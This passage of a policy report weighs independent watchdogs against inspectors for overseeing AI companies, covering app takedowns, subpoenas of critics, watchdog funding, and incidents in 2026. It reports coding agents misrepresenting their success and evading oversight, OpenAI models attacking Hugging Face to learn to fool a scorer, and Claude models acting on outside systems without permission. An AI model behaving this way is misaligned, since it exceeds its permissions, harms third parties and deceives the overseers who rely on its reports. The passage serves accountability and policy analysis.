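Staff could start with reports from people who have been right before. But according to Stenberg, most reports to curl come from people who have never contacted the project before, so most reports would go to the back of the queue. This would particularly hurt whistleblowers, who may have only one thing to report in a lifetime.

Using only bad reputations would be safer. The SEC can already bar people from its rewards programme if they make three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five claimants in 2025. If it also grouped tips by sender, staff could read only a sample of the 12,000 from its two most frequent senders, who account for about 44% of the total. This would require no AI, but staff could miss a serious tip among those they didn't read.

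With **AI triage**, software could read every report first and pass to staff only those that look valid. If it passed along 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, staff would receive 72 valid and 992 invalid reports from the 10,000 poor reports in the first table. Checking them would take 2,128 hours, or about 30 hours per valid report. The office would find 72 valid reports instead of 50, for about the same work as before AI.

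The eight it missed might not be random. Software trained on past cases will probably do worst with reports that describe new kinds of abuse, or that are written badly or in a language it handles poorly. Staff could check for this by sampling the rejected reports, as journalists can with a large leak.

Software may also be better at judging whether a claim is true than whether it matters. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model flagged five vulnerabilities in curl as "confirmed". Curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

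Grouping duplicates is a less risky job for AI. etn.se's *New problem* reported that different people can send in the same software flaw several days running. An office that grouped such reports could investigate once and still answer everyone. It would also need to record how many people sent each one, since a second witness can make an accusation much more credible.

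## How are watchers silenced or turned to others' purposes?

A true report can go unnoticed among a great many others, even if nobody intends it. Powerful people can also silence watchers deliberately by closing the channels they publish through, burdening them with legal costs or putting pressure on their funding. Or they can leave the watchers alone and use the watchers' findings against somebody weaker.

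### Apps that disappeared

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously tell others nearby where they had seen immigration agents. Apple approved it in April 2025, and hundreds of thousands of people downloaded it. On 2 October Apple removed it from the App Store. Pam Bondi, then US Attorney General, said the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", as Allyn (2025) reported in *Legal experts condemn Apple bowing to White House's request*. Google removed a similar app but said the department had not approached it first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps after pressure*.

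Officials said they were protecting agents. Eight days earlier, a gunman on a rooftop had fired at an ICE facility in Dallas, killing two detainees. An ICE official said the gunman had used apps that track agents while planning the attack, according to CBS News' *Suspect in Dallas ICE facility shooting was targeting ICE agents, acted alone*. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said more narrowly that the gunman had "searched apps" of this kind, as quoted in Fox News' *Kennedy sounds alarm on dangerous 'patterns' with anti-ICE rhetoric after deadly shooting*. The gunman attacked a building with a fixed address, so a live map of agents would have been little help to him. A future attacker could still use one to find agents making an arrest on the street. Apple made this argument in a July 2026 letter to Congress, calling precise locations a "potential roadmap for targeted violence".

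That reason doesn't fit another app that Apple removed the same week. Eyes Up, created by Mark Hodges of Indiana, archives videos of ICE operations. Moderators check each video before publishing it, and the app gives no live locations. Novaknown's *Apple's ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) pointed out the mismatch, and added that Apple Maps, Google Maps and Waze still let drivers report police. Apple told Hodges that Eyes Up broke its rule against "mean-spirited" content, although it had approved the app a month earlier. Eyes Up is also a better example of monitoring the powerful than ICEBlock, which people could use to avoid agents, because its stored videos can be evidence of what agents did.

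American officials may criticise an app and try to persuade a company to drop it, but they may not threaten the company. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the same year, it ruled that people could not sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than a platform's own policies, had caused the removals they complained about. Calvert (2026) writes in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that another such lawsuit was inevitable after those rulings.

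Bondi's boast made the connection easier to prove. Hodges's company and Kassandra Rosado sued her in February 2026. Rosado's Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago had nearly 100,000 members before Facebook disabled it. Bondi claimed credit for that removal too, according to *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*, a summary by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. In April a federal judge found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that the tech companies might face prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. His *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred even informal pressure on Facebook to suppress the group. In November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort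 to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

The settlement restrains officials but doesn't require Apple to restore anything. When the case ended, Eyes Up was available from its website and Google's store, but Apple had rejected Hodges's appeal. The victory took 13 months, during which agents shot three people in Minneapolis and iPhone users could not download an app designed to store footage of such events.

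ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, has filed a separate suit. The government says Apple had its own reasons to remove the app. Aaron says he abandoned an Android version, changed his travel plans and switched to encrypted communications after officials warned him he was under investigation. By mid-November the judge had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the suit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has asked Apple for a full list of the apps it removed. As of late September Apple had not provided one, so nobody outside the company knows how many other archives it took down.

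### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A company can fire an employee who causes trouble, but it needs other ways to put pressure on an outside group. Legal demands work well because a small group must spend time and money answering them even if it has done nothing wrong.

In 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs its rival xAI, was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised the company. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which was then campaigning for SB 53. Calvin, who later disputed OpenAI's reading of its safety framework, said the subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

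Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them. That is a fair question to ask a group that has filed a brief in the lawsuit, but a weaker reason to subpoena the Midas Project, which said it had no part in Musk's case. Tyler Johnston, its founder, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Both groups denied taking money from Musk. Calvin said Encode sent OpenAI its objections and never got an answer.

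Even a subpoena that produces no documents can do damage. Johnston said insurers refused to cover his group afterwards. A former employee who had talked to him in confidence might also have hesitated to do so again. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas did not silence the Midas Project, though, and the following February it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

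X, which Musk also controls, went further and sued its critics. In 2023 it sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising from CCDH, the group that later counted Grok's images. A judge dismissed the case, relying largely on a California law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which use the courts to punish speech. The law lets a judge end such a case early and usually makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. X appealed the dismissal.

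The same year, X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog. Media Matters had published screenshots of advertisements from companies such as IBM and Apple beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and several advertisers had then suspended their spending. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared beside the posts. It said Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and had refreshed the page until the advertisements and posts appeared together, a combination almost no ordinary user would have seen. As with the disputed chatbot tests, publishing more data could settle such an objection without a lawsuit.

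X brought that case in a federal court in Texas, where defendants can't use the state's anti-SLAPP law. In August 2024 the judge allowed it to proceed. By July 2025, according to the New York Times, Media Matters had incurred about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months, defending itself against Musk and government investigations that followed. It had also laid off staff. By then, no court had found its report false or unlawful.

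These cases make it riskier to be the one who speaks up in the volunteer's dilemma, even for groups that X and OpenAI never sued or subpoenaed. A small organisation that expects to win still has to survive until the case ends. Broader anti-SLAPP laws would help, since CCDH's case was dismissed after eight months, while Media Matters was still paying lawyers after 20.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

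Groups that watch AI companies earn little from their findings, so most depend on donors, and few donors are interested. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with most of the companies these groups criticise. He says he has moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he should not profit from it personally, but a rival may still suspect bias.

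OpenAI's subpoenas reflected a suspicion that watchdogs were working for Musk. That seems unlikely even of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group that might seem the most plausible suspect because Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. FLI later received far more from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In July 2025 a panel of experts convened by FLI graded AI companies on safety, and it gave Musk's company xAI a D, OpenAI a C and Anthropic the top grade, a C+.

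Other critics say the money serves a movement rather than a company. Many donors and staff in AI safety have ties to effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and often worry that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping the Horizon Institute for Public Service pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics said this shifted lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to rules that big companies could easily afford. Horizon replied that it did not use its fellows to promote a policy agenda.

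Both sides could be telling the truth. A foundation can shape a field without giving orders, because groups that share its concerns will get money and others may close. Ten groups with the same donor may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shared funding is a reason to check a watchdog's work, but not to dismiss it. Anyone can compare the Midas Project's quotations with OpenAI's documents, regardless of who funded the work.

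Money from the companies being watched is probably a more serious problem. Epoch AI, which used satellite images to check Musk's claims about Colossus 2, also created a difficult mathematics test for AI called FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. METR, the outside evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free model access and computing credits, which a company could withdraw after a harsh report.

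### The Minnesota day-care video

On 26 December 2025 Nick Shirley, a 23-year-old YouTuber, posted a 42-minute video about day-care centres in Minneapolis run by Somali Americans. He visited about ten centres with a local man who read out how much public money each had received. At several, Shirley found locked doors, saw no children, or met staff who would not let him in. He said he had uncovered more than $110 million of fraud in a single day. Within days the video had more than 100 million views on X, and Vice President JD Vance praised it.

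Minnesota had a real problem with fraud. Federal prosecutors had charged 78 people, and won more than 50 convictions, over a scheme centred on the nonprofit Feeding Our Future. They said the scheme stole about $250 million meant to feed children during the pandemic. Most of the defendants were of Somali descent, though the nonprofit's founder, whom a jury convicted in March 2025, was not. Some day-care centres had also cheated the state, usually by billing for children who never came. In 2019 Minnesota's legislative auditor reported that prosecutors had proved $5 million to $6 million of such fraud over several years. The auditor thought the true total was higher but could not substantiate a claim that it reached $100 million a year.

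Shirley's visits were weak evidence of that kind of fraud. A day-care centre has good reason to keep its door locked when strangers arrive with a camera, and some centres open late in the day. To show overbilling, an investigator has to compare a centre's bills with its attendance records over weeks. State officials said inspectors had made unannounced visits to the centres within the previous six months and had not found fraud, though inspection records listed many other violations, such as gaps in staff training. In the week after the video, inspectors returned to nine centres and found children at eight. The ninth had not yet opened for the day. These visits weren't conclusive either, because a centre with children present can still bill for others who are absent. The state said it was still investigating four of the centres.

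The federal government acted before anyone had done that work. On 30 December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was freezing child-care payments to Minnesota, and its deputy secretary cited Shirley's "excellent work". The payments were worth about $185 million a year and helped support 19,000 children, most of them at centres that nobody in the video had accused. A week later HHS froze about $10 billion in child-care and family aid to five states led by Democrats, but a judge then temporarily blocked the freeze. The Department of Homeland Security had started Operation Metro Surge before the video appeared, but it sent many more agents in January and gave fraud as one reason.

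Day-care operators reported threatening calls and messages. The manager of one Minneapolis centre that faced no charges said someone had broken in and taken enrolment papers. People with cameras also began turning up at Somali-run day cares in other states, including small ones in private homes. Washington's Attorney General said his office had heard from providers facing accusations "with little to no fact-checking".

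Shirley was partly monitoring the powerful, since Minnesota's government had paid out the money and had missed large frauds before. Governor Tim Walz ended his campaign for a third term ten days after the video came out. But the people who found strangers at their doors ran small businesses. A watcher can also serve a powerful party's purposes without taking its money or orders. The video was useful to a president who had called Somali immigrants "garbage" that month, and to state Republicans, who said they had worked with Shirley. That doesn't make his accusations false, and he may have sincerely wanted to expose fraud.

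Publicity didn't necessarily help to punish fraud, either. In January Joseph Thompson, the federal prosecutor who had led the Minnesota fraud cases, resigned with several colleagues amid a dispute over the investigation of Renee Good's death. More videos could not replace his knowledge of how to turn suspicious bills into convictions.

### Neighbours who watched for the state

East Germany shows how many citizens a state can recruit to watch others on its behalf. By the late 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 unofficial informers, about 1% of the population. Informers reported secretly on colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives, so people could not know whom to avoid. If informers had been distributed at random, a workplace of 100 people would have had a 63% chance of containing at least one.

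Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated what this did to people after the state collapsed. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. Each district office ran its own recruitment, and some recruited much more than others, so two such counties could be similar in most ways but have quite different numbers of informers. The researchers used each district's general level of recruitment to predict how many informers a county had. They did this because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented, which could distort a simple comparison of places with many and few informers.

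After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and had less confidence in public institutions. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The comparison assumes that no other difference between the districts produced these effects, and such a difference is hard to rule out completely. If the assumption holds, the harm lasted for decades after the informers stopped reporting.

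When a state recruits citizens to watch one another, the loss of trust also weakens the cooperation they would need to watch the state or other powerful actors. Two engineers who suspect each other of informing won't compare notes about a skipped safety test, and neighbours who fear each other won't organise to sue a polluter.

### Telling the two apart

The technology is no guide, since Shirley and the people who filmed immigration agents used much the same cameras. These features are more useful:

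| Case | Who was watched | Who could act on the reports | Could the watched reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes Up | Armed federal agents | Voters, courts, state prosecutors | Yes, in public |
| The Midas Project on OpenAI | A frontier AI developer | California's Attorney General | Yes, and OpenAI did |
| The day-care video | Small businesses and, through them, a state government | The federal government | Yes, but the freeze came within days |
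| Stasi informers | Neighbours and colleagues | The secret police | No, they never saw the reports |

Power is relative, so the first two columns should be read together. Monitoring restrains the powerful when the people it exposes are stronger than the watchers and someone independent of both decides what happens next. It serves the powerful when the strongest party receives the reports and chooses whom to punish. The Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's suit against xAI would have moved that case closer to the second situation by letting the government decide whether a court could hear it.

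It is harder for outsiders to tell whether watchers are free to choose their targets. A published list of donors helps, but a record of criticising allies and funders as well as opponents is a better sign. FLI's low grade for xAI is some evidence of this kind. Stasi informers had no such freedom, because they reported to the Stasi itself.

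## Can distributed monitoring replace central oversight of AI?

Independent watchers can replace an inspector only where they can see what the inspector would see. The table compares five kinds of abuse by an AI company. Its entries are rough judgements based on the cases so far. "Inspectors" means regulators or appointed evaluators who have access to the company.

| Abuse | Public | Users | Staff | Inspectors |
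|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful power plant | Yes, from images, permits and noise | No better than the public | Yes, including what managers knew | Yes |
| Broken public promise | Only if published documents reveal it | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, from internal records |
| Harmful outputs | Yes, if people post them | Yes, in their own conversations | Yes, across many users | Yes, by testing |
| Unsafe internal use of a model | Only if it affects someone outside | No | Yes, if they read the logs | Yes, if they can read the logs |
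| Hidden loyalty built into a model | No | Hardly ever | Those who built it | Perhaps, but no test is reliable |

Users can sometimes detect more than offensive or false answers. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for people. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, and evaded oversight in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. Zhang could find such cases because she had records of the agents' work, but outsiders have no such records of what a company's models do internally.

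### Who noticed the incidents of 2026?

In several tests in 2026, AI models acted on outside computer systems without permission.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How long it took | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Two to four days; OpenAI took nine to trace the attack to its models | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
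| Claude models entered outside systems in four cases | Anthropic, by searching its records | About seven months for a case from January | Anthropic, from 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 acted outside a British government test in July | The testers | Public within five weeks | The testers, on 4 August |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack with software that uses an AI model to pick out real threats among routine security alerts. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers for this work because the safeguards on leading commercial models couldn't distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack and had blocked it. The company still couldn't determine whose model had carried out the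 attack.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen a warning sign in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an agent used the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found that their own models were responsible.

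Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' behavior in tests and reported three cases on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff discovered these in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth case in them. The prospect of METR's review thus exposed a case before METR read the files, much as the announcement of an audit reduced missing spending in the Indonesian villages Olken studied.

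Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious in them. A person who spent a minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so an independent investigator might want to repeat the search with different software.

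The third incident affected a real software project and shows that inspectors can cause accidents as well as find them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published the findings itself and has stopped routinely allowing internet access in such tests.

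No journalist, watchdog or ordinary user was the first to notice any of these incidents. But regulators didn't discover the OpenAI or Anthropic cases either, so the incidents don't clearly favor central oversight. In each case, whoever noticed first had access to the records of a computer system, either the attacker's or the victim's.

Outsiders had more influence on what happened next. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives publicly demanded details and that OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI published one on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and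 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and corrected an important error in press accounts, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to a test. According to Forlini, the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. But the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. It left out late May, when an OpenAI team saw the early signs, and most of the week in which the company failed to notice the attack.

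### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an evaluator can add to what a company publishes. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a fuller private version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough.

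The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they had only the private report and could not examine Anthropic's systems.

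METR had much better access for its November work. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix safety problems.

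In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

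The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

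Both the monitoring examples and the acceleration figures looked better in the published report than in private. Readers who relied on the report would have been somewhat too optimistic, although METR still judged the risk to be low.

### The weaknesses of central oversight

Readers can't check most of METR's November assessment, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. METR kept the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

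METR also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to Akinai, Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis under the newer arrangement. But no law requires the company to keep giving the evaluators access. OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was its technical contact for METR. Whatever the reason, the dismissal shows how easily an evaluator can lose a source of help.

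In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. His criticism of METR's authority is fair, but METR wasn't merely a friendly audience, since its findings embarrassed Anthropic.

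A government inspector wouldn't need the company's permission but would answer to politicians. The Justice Department took xAI's side in court, and a government that sides with a supplier in this way might also inspect that supplier leniently and an opponent harshly. Anthropic might have reason to worry about hostile inspections because it has clashed with the US Department of War (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

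Companies can also try to shape the law before inspections begin. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the bill seemed to set an extremely high bar for the government to block an AI system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company could have handled the bill better. Amodei also defended outside scrutiny, saying "strong antibodies against corporate power" were healthy and that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise Anthropic almost every day.

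### When an alarm comes too late

Most distributed monitoring raises an alarm after something has gone wrong, so it works only if there is still time to limit the damage. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but nobody could make similar repairs after an engineered pandemic, or after an AI system or a small group had seized lasting control of a country.

The threat of punishment works badly for such harms even if detection is certain. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion in expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem,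 and it is a reason for someone to check the company's precautions before an accident happens.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hypothesised that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at global governance and at preventing dangerous acts. He left open whether this was true. He considered constant surveillance of everyone, with AI scanning the recordings, as one possible response, but recognised the danger of tyranny.

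Bostrom was thinking largely of individuals who might use a cheap, highly destructive weapon. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, an authority could apply his argument by watching those companies and their data centres instead of every home. This narrower monitoring would be less effective if dangerous models became cheap to copy. Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone could also cause a different irreversible harm, because a government could use it to find its opponents before they organise.

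Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, fears that outcome more. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that no company, government or AI system should have "a monopoly on intelligence". He accepts that the risks are real and supports safeguards. But he points out that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were real too, as were the terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, and that Americans later decided the loss of liberty had not been worth it. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future.

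Barak's examples come from dangers that the country survived, so people could later judge whether they had overreacted. That isn't possible after a harm nobody can undo. He wants society to be empirical about both risks and safeguards, but evidence about a first catastrophe may not arrive until it happens. His argument is more persuasive about who should control preventive powers than about whether anyone should have them.

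In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on every frontier AI developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check safety commitments and report incidents. He cited the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. These evaluators could notice a dangerous experiment before it harmed anyone, but noticing it wouldn't be enough to stop it. In November, Amodei therefore also proposed giving the government power to block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Of the four positions, his offers the most direct protection against an irreversible accident at an AI company, as long as the law doesn't leave the final decision to the company.

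Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens outside the companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack that might otherwise close it for months. Resilience therefore makes fewer harms irreversible, and many independent watchers can contribute to it, as Hugging Face did by catching the attack on its own servers. Resilience offers less protection against a pandemic that spreads faster than a vaccine, or a government that has already taken control of the courts.

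The three researchers expect people and organisations to adapt slowly to AI, which would limit how quickly it changes society. If they are right, there should be more time to respond to alarms. METR's finding about Anthropic is some evidence that there may be less time, although AI capabilities can improve much faster than society puts them to use.

### Joining the two

Outside watchers and inspectors could do more together than separately, but one group may do less because the other exists. Suppose inspectors would catch 60% of dangerous uses of a model before they caused harm, and employees would report 30% of those the inspectors missed. Together they would catch 72%. If employees assumed the inspectors would catch nearly everything and reported only 10% of the missed uses, the total would fall to 64%. Gonzalez and colleagues found signs of this effect in Indonesian villages that faced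 an audit.

**Duties to disclose** would give outsiders facts that they can't collect themselves. The United States has no such general duty. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that finds alarming behaviour while testing its AI may not have to tell the public if there was no data breach or harm to investors or consumers. By contrast, companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

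The main objection to such a duty is that it penalises companies that monitor their models. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and had four serious cases to report, while a company that searched no transcripts could truthfully say it had found no cases. Disclosure rules would therefore need to require companies to monitor their models, as OpenAI has proposed in California. That would be expensive. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said its own stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

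**A right to sue** would help when the authorities ignore a breach, as the NAACP's case against xAI has shown. For AI safety, legislators could limit this right to duties that a judge can easily check, such as publishing a safety framework or filing an incident report on time. Judges then wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe, and plaintiffs might find it easier to show an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over campaign information that a law entitled them to see, though it has since become stricter about what counts as an injury.

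The cost would fall on the courts and on whichever side lost or could not recover its legal fees. Companies would object that rivals and campaigners could use the lawsuits to harass them. A narrow right to sue would reduce that problem, but it would also let a company win by filing a useless report on time. A lawsuit that takes a year would also be too slow to address a danger that may arrive next week.

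Protected channels could connect employees to evaluators before anything goes wrong. An engineer who saw forbidden internet access could tell an on-site evaluator, if the law protected that conversation as it protects a report to a regulator. The direct costs would be small, mainly secure communications and legal advice. But companies would reasonably worry about leaks of trade secrets, or of weaknesses that attackers could use. The law could therefore protect only conversations with evaluators who have agreed to keep such details confidential. Evaluators would also need to talk to many employees routinely, or managers could guess who had reported a problem.

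The last measure is **a body required to answer credible reports**. SB 53 doesn't require California to review reports from the public. A stronger law could require an office to acknowledge every report, investigate those with first-hand evidence or documents, and publish its reasons when it takes no action. If the office missed a deadline, the person who sent the report could ask a court to order it to answer, though the court couldn't dictate what the answer should be.

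Such a body would need extensive access. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of why AI agents misbehave. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR added that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

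The office would need a large staff, and the main objection is that a duty to answer reports would invite more of them than even a large staff could check. The office might then dismiss difficult cases to meet its deadlines. A clear standard for credible evidence would help, but it would also make the office more likely to reject an unusual warning.

To prevent irreversible harm, the body would also need the power to order a pause while it investigated. A false alarm could delay valuable work and cost a company millions. A short time limit, with a judge's approval for any extension, would limit these losses and make the power harder to abuse. But if investigators couldn't establish the facts in time, the judge would have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing them.
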